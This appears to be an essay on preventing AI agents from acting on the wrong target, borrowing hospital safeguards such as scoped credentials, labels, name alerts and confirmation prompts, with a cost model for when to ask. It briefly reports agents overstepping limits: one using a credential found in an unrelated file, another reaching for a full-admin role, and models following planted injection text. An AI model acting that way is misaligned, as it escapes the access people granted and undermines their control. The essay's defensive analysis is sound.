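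*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more independent check called PAuth. The user's request goes to both the agent and each server involved, and each server uses its own language model to work out which call it should receive. Suppose a user asks to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account. Chase's server should receive a call to transfer to Citi a quarter of the balance that Citi reports, and Citi signs the balance so the agent can't change it. If the balance is $400, a $100 payment to Citi goes through, but a payment of $101, or of $100 to anyone else, triggers a question to the user.

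PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks in a test and blocked all 634 calls in which the researchers had changed an amount or recipient, substituted a tool or skipped a condition. Zero false alarms in 100 tasks is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. The larger limitation is that Sharma and colleagues assume every request is unambiguous. If the user has two payees called Bob, the bank's model may pick the same wrong Bob as the agent.

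A checker can also start from the agent's own plan, as ProvenanceGuard does. Its developers considered having it work out a separate plan, but decided this would take longer and might conflict with correct plans. The existing version makes an average of 3.6 model calls per task and costs 1.1 cents, compared with 0.3 cents for a single prompt. It takes 2.9 seconds with a fast hosted model and 7.5 seconds with a small local model. The latter is similar to the 6.6 seconds ID reentry took, but a user can do something else while ProvenanceGuard runs.

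The closest equivalent of ID-reentry would have the user type the target's name before seeing which target the agent chose. The typed name would be new evidence of what the user intended, and a program could compare it with the target in the agent's tool call. No trial appears to have tested this with users of agents.

### Distinct names and photographs

In hospitals, distinct names for newborns and photographs of patients can help staff notice at a glance that they have the wrong chart. Agents and their supervisors need similar help, because an identifier may reveal nothing about its target. At PocketOS, for example, the volume's identifier didn't show that the volume held the live customer database. A label such as "live customer database, also used by staging" would be more useful.

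This kind of label also has a precedent in hospitals. The 2016 US guidance on patient identification recommended that test versions of a record system look clearly different from the live one, and that invented test patients have names that show they aren't real. Weatherford and colleagues moved both recommendations to a guide on managing record systems.

The evidence for labels on agents' targets is indirect. In Anthropic's replays of a security incident, a notice forbidding access restrained the model far more than proof that the company was real did. A label may therefore work better if it states both what the target is and what the agent may do to it. The server should also generate the label from current data, because an old note that a volume is "for staging" could lead an agent to act on the wrong volume.

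Photographs would mainly help the user. Weatherford and colleagues cite a simulation in which people noticed wrong-patient errors sooner when the record included a photograph. Similarly, a user about to share a budget might see Alex Kumar's photograph in the approval prompt and realize the agent had picked the wrong Alex. The photograph wouldn't help the agent, because the agent doesn't know which Alex the user means.

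### Check digits

People mistype identifiers, agents can garble them, and other software can alter them on the way to the server. A check digit would catch many of these errors. *GRASP* (2026), a paper on agents that improve their own written rules, includes a rule for agents working in health records. One of the failures it lists is a search that used a patient's record number with part of it missing.

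As in hospitals, it would pass a valid number that belongs to the wrong target.

Check digits also add little where identifiers are long and random. An eight-character identifier with 16 possible values per character has about 4.3 billion combinations. If a company has 10,000 files, a randomly garbled identifier has about 1 chance in 430,000 of matching one of them, so the server will almost always return an error saying the file doesn't exist. Check digits are more useful for short numbers issued in sequence. If jobs 4127 and 4172 both exist, swapping the last two digits sends the action to the wrong job.

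The rule in *GRASP* could be extended into a stronger check. It requires the agent to search for the patient by record number and use the internal identifier that the server returns. The rule is meant to prevent malformed requests, and by itself it would not catch a valid number that belonged to the wrong patient. But a patient record normally includes a name and birth date, which a program could compare with the user's request before allowing an order.

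### Name alerts

A name alert tells staff about a similar patient they may not have thought of. An agent can also overlook a second possible target, especially if its search returns only the first match. The equivalent safeguard for agents is a rule to stop and ask which target is meant whenever a search returns several close matches that all fit the request.

This version has better evidence than most. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the newest models never acted when a search listed both matching records or reported two matches, but nearly always acted when it returned only the first record. The safeguard therefore depends at least as much on the search tool as on the agent.

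*SMART Permission Tickets*, a draft standard for access to health records, uses signed authorisations, called tickets, that identify a patient by details such as name, birth date and record number. The hospital's server must find the matching record, and must refuse the request if it finds none or can't tell which of several is right. The shop in tau-bench instead returned the first match.

Alerts that check only for similar names would miss most errors in hospitals, and perhaps among agents too. In Suresh Babu and Indukuri's experiment, only 13 of the 78 wrong choices under direct action involved a shared name or a name used in several systems. The others involved timing or requests that the task didn't give enough information to resolve. An agent should therefore respond to any other plausible target, such as a second launch event in the same week, whatever its name.

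### One record at a time

The one-record rule, which limits clinicians to one open chart at a time, was meant to keep them from placing orders in the wrong patient's chart after an interruption, but a randomised trial found no benefit. Agents can also confuse tasks they handle together. They did so when researchers sent a status report about one order to a task about another.

Under the hospital rule, an agent would have to close one customer's record before opening the next. A stricter option is to give the agent a credential, the digital key that a server checks before running a call, that works for only one customer or patient.

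| | One open record | Credential for one patient |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Charts on the screen | Records the server will change |
| An order for a different patient | Possible after opening that chart | Refused |
| Depends on attention during the task | Yes | No |
| Main remaining error | Opening the wrong chart | Issuing the credential for the wrong patient |

The trial doesn't show whether the stricter option, a credential limited to one patient, works. Clinicians restricted to one open record could still close the right chart, open the wrong one and place an order there. The restriction also changed little, because unrestricted clinicians kept to one record in two-thirds of their sessions anyway. A credential limited to Mr Adams would block every order for Mr Brown, even if nobody was paying attention.

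Most credentials on the web are much broader. Under OAuth, the usual system for giving one program access to another, a user who wants an agent to send Bob $100 has to let it make transfers in general. Sharma and colleagues note that the bank never learns that Bob was the intended recipient.

Health records already have a standard for narrower access. HL7's *SMART App Launch*, from the organisation behind the main formats for exchanging health data, describes how it works:

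1. A clinician opens a patient's chart and starts an app from it.
2. The app asks for specific permissions, such as reading that patient's test results.
3. The record system decides whether to agree, then sends the app a credential and the patient's identifier.
4. The app presents the credential with each request for data.

If the app starts outside the record, the system can show the user a list of patients to choose from. Whether the app starts inside or outside the record, a person can still choose the wrong patient, and the credential will then confine the agent to that patient's record.

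The limit can also cause an error. HL7 warns that the app will not necessarily update if the clinician moves to another chart. Suppose a doctor starts an ordering agent from Mr Adams's chart, switches to Mr Brown's, and asks for "a blood count for this patient". The credential still covers only Mr Adams, so the agent can place the order for him but not for Mr Brown. It would help to show the patient's name in the agent's window and to refuse any request that names somebody else.

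Hospitals have begun to deploy assistants that use this standard. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes one that runs inside the record system of a Brussels hospital. In five months, 1,028 users had 14,910 conversations with it, mostly to find information or write documents. The study measured adoption, so it provides no evidence about wrong-patient errors.

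How much protection a credential gives depends on whose it is. According to Fire Arrow's vendor documentation, *Agentic LLM Access to FHIR Data*, an assistant using a patient's credential can access only that patient's data, while an assistant using a nurse's credential can access data for every patient the nurse can. If the nurse looks after 30 patients, the assistant can still pick the wrong one.

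Some systems rely on written instructions instead. In *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that deal with emotional users, a telehealth agent's policy allows it to help only one patient per conversation, with an exception for the caller's children or elderly parents. The instruction alone does not prevent the agent from opening another record. But the exception is realistic, and it shows that a credential strictly limited to one patient could prevent a parent from booking appointments for two children.

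The best experimental evidence comes from *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026). Five small models worked on 128 invented tasks involving files, calendars, mail and payments, and read text written to make them do something else. Hagverdiyev recorded each model's next request and sent the identical request to servers with different credentials, so a credential could not look safer only because the model happened to behave better with it.

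The models made 2,054 requests outside their tasks. With a broad credential, 1,649 of these ran and did harm. With credentials limited to particular actions and resources, none did, and the servers refused none of the 2,463 permitted requests. After a refusal, the models chose a safe next step in 54% to 100% of attempts, depending on the model and the type of credential.

These results show that a correctly restricted credential limits the harm from an agent's wrong choices, but not that the restriction can be set correctly in practice, because the researchers specified the permitted targets for every task. A program that has to turn "email Alex" into a credential must still choose between Alex Chen and Alex Kumar, as the agent did. The unwanted requests also came mostly from planted attacks, not from misread names.

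An agent can also need more access during a task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that new subgoals can change what an agent needs, and that a single set of permissions broad enough for every task will be too broad for most. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends limiting permissions to the current task and requiring explicit authorisation for anything beyond it. Each authorisation request interrupts someone, so *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should measure wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

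*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues for this approach on the grounds that nobody can misuse a credential that was never issued, however capable the agent. This holds only if the agent can't obtain another credential. The PocketOS agent found its credential in an unrelated file, much as clinicians got around the one-record limit by using a colleague's log-in. In another case, from Anthropic, an agent that was supposed to set up read-only billing access tried to use a role with full administrative control, but the company's automatic check stopped it.

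A narrow credential also can't prevent an agent from using one patient's information to treat another. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) rates this as a realistic risk when a system reuses an agent's memory across users. An order based on Mr Adams's test results could then go into Mr Brown's record with a valid credential for Mr Brown. Clearing the agent's memory between patients would address this. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test of agents in health records, goes further by giving each task its own server, loaded with the relevant patient's record. This isolates patients well, but if the server holds no other patient's record, the test can't detect wrong-patient orders.

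### Human confirmation

Clinicians could dismiss the ID-verify alert with one click, and users can approve an agent's action just as quickly. Approval prompts also often show only the agent's choice, so a user who reads "Share with Alex Kumar?" has to remember Alex Chen to notice a mix-up.

Suresh Babu and Indukuri suggest a question that lists both men named Alex by full name and team. The user then has to choose between them and has no "allow" button to press out of habit. The prompt should name the closest alternative whenever it fits the request almost as well as the chosen target. For an irreversible action, even a less likely alternative may be worth naming. If there is only one Alex, a second name would confuse the user.

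The experiment didn't test whether users understand such questions, but the altered tau-bench tasks suggest that it helps to ask about a detail that differs between the candidates.

People may scrutinize actions more closely when they review several in one decision. Users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than single actions, though possibly for reasons unrelated to errors. Of the 100 tasks in Sharma and colleagues' test, 44 needed at least three tool calls and 26 needed at least five, so approving every call would soon become tedious. However, Yan found that people who saw 10 prompts caught no more unwanted actions than people who saw 18. A plan may help more by showing people the purpose of the work than by reducing the number of prompts.

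Approving a plan protects against misdirected actions only if the plan names the exact targets. If a user approves "find the old launch plan and delete it", the agent can still choose the wrong file afterwards. It would be safer for the agent to do the read-only searches first, list the exact files in the plan, and ask again if any of them changes.

### When a question is worth the interruption

Asking about everything would make agents useless, so the decision should depend partly on whether somebody could undo a mistake. Let p be the chance that the agent has the right target. Let u be the chance that somebody notices a mistake in time to undo it, R the cost of undoing it, and L the loss if nobody does. Then:

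cost of a wrong target = u × R + (1 − u) × L

As with the confidence gate, the agent should ask if:

(1 − p) × cost of a wrong target > cost of asking

The figures in the table are invented and measure minutes of people's time. A question takes one minute, including the interruption, and the user always identifies the right target in reply.

| Action | u | R | L | Cost of a wrong target | Act without asking if p is above |
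|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a document to read | 100% | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | Any value |
| Move a file to the bin | 90% | 2 | 120 | 13.8 | 92.8% |
| Delete a file permanently | 0% | – | 120 | 120 | 99.2% |
| Email a contract to a client | 0% | – | 600 | 600 | 99.8% |

An agent that is 95% sure it has the right file should move it to the bin without asking, but should ask before deleting it permanently. Making an action reversible can therefore reduce how often the agent needs to ask, as well as protect data. Railway does this by delaying deletions for 48 hours. Such a delay is more useful than making the agent pause before it acts, because it gives the owner time to notice a mistake, while a pause gives the agent no new information.

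Reversibility helps only if somebody notices the mistake. If the file in the bin belongs to a colleague who rarely opens it, u might be 30% instead of 90%. The time lost to a wrong target then rises to 84.6 minutes, and the agent should be at least 98.8% sure before acting. Simple risk levels can fail to reflect how easily an action can be undone. Suresh Babu and Indukuri rate deleting and cancelling as "critical" and sending as "high", but a deleted file may be easier to recover than a confidential email.

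The rule also depends on a realistic estimate of p, which an agent's stated confidence may not provide. Users don't always answer correctly, either. If questions prevented only half of the wrong choices, asking about the bin would be worthwhile only when p was below about 85.5%. Frequent questions could prevent even fewer wrong choices by teaching people to answer without reading.

### Will better models make these errors rare?

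Much of this effort may well become unnecessary. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the newest models always stopped when a search showed two matching records, while earlier models sometimes did not. Agents also almost never acted out of scope when the user named the target. If this progress continues, p will be higher for most requests, and agents following the rule above will ask fewer questions.

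But a better model can't recover information that isn't there. Suppose a user who knows both Alexes writes only "email Alex", and 70% of such requests have meant Chen. If nothing else distinguishes them, the best possible guess is wrong 30% of the time. For an agent that never asks, this sets a minimum error rate:

minimum error rate = share of requests that nothing available can settle × chance that the best guess is wrong

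If 1 request in 200 is unsettled in this way, the minimum is 0.5% × 30%, or 150 misdirected actions per 100,000 requests. A more capable agent might reduce the share of unsettled requests by searching old messages or remembering the user's habits. For the rest, its advantage would be recognising that it has to ask.

Recognising this takes more than a better model, because the agent's search tools also have to show it every plausible match.
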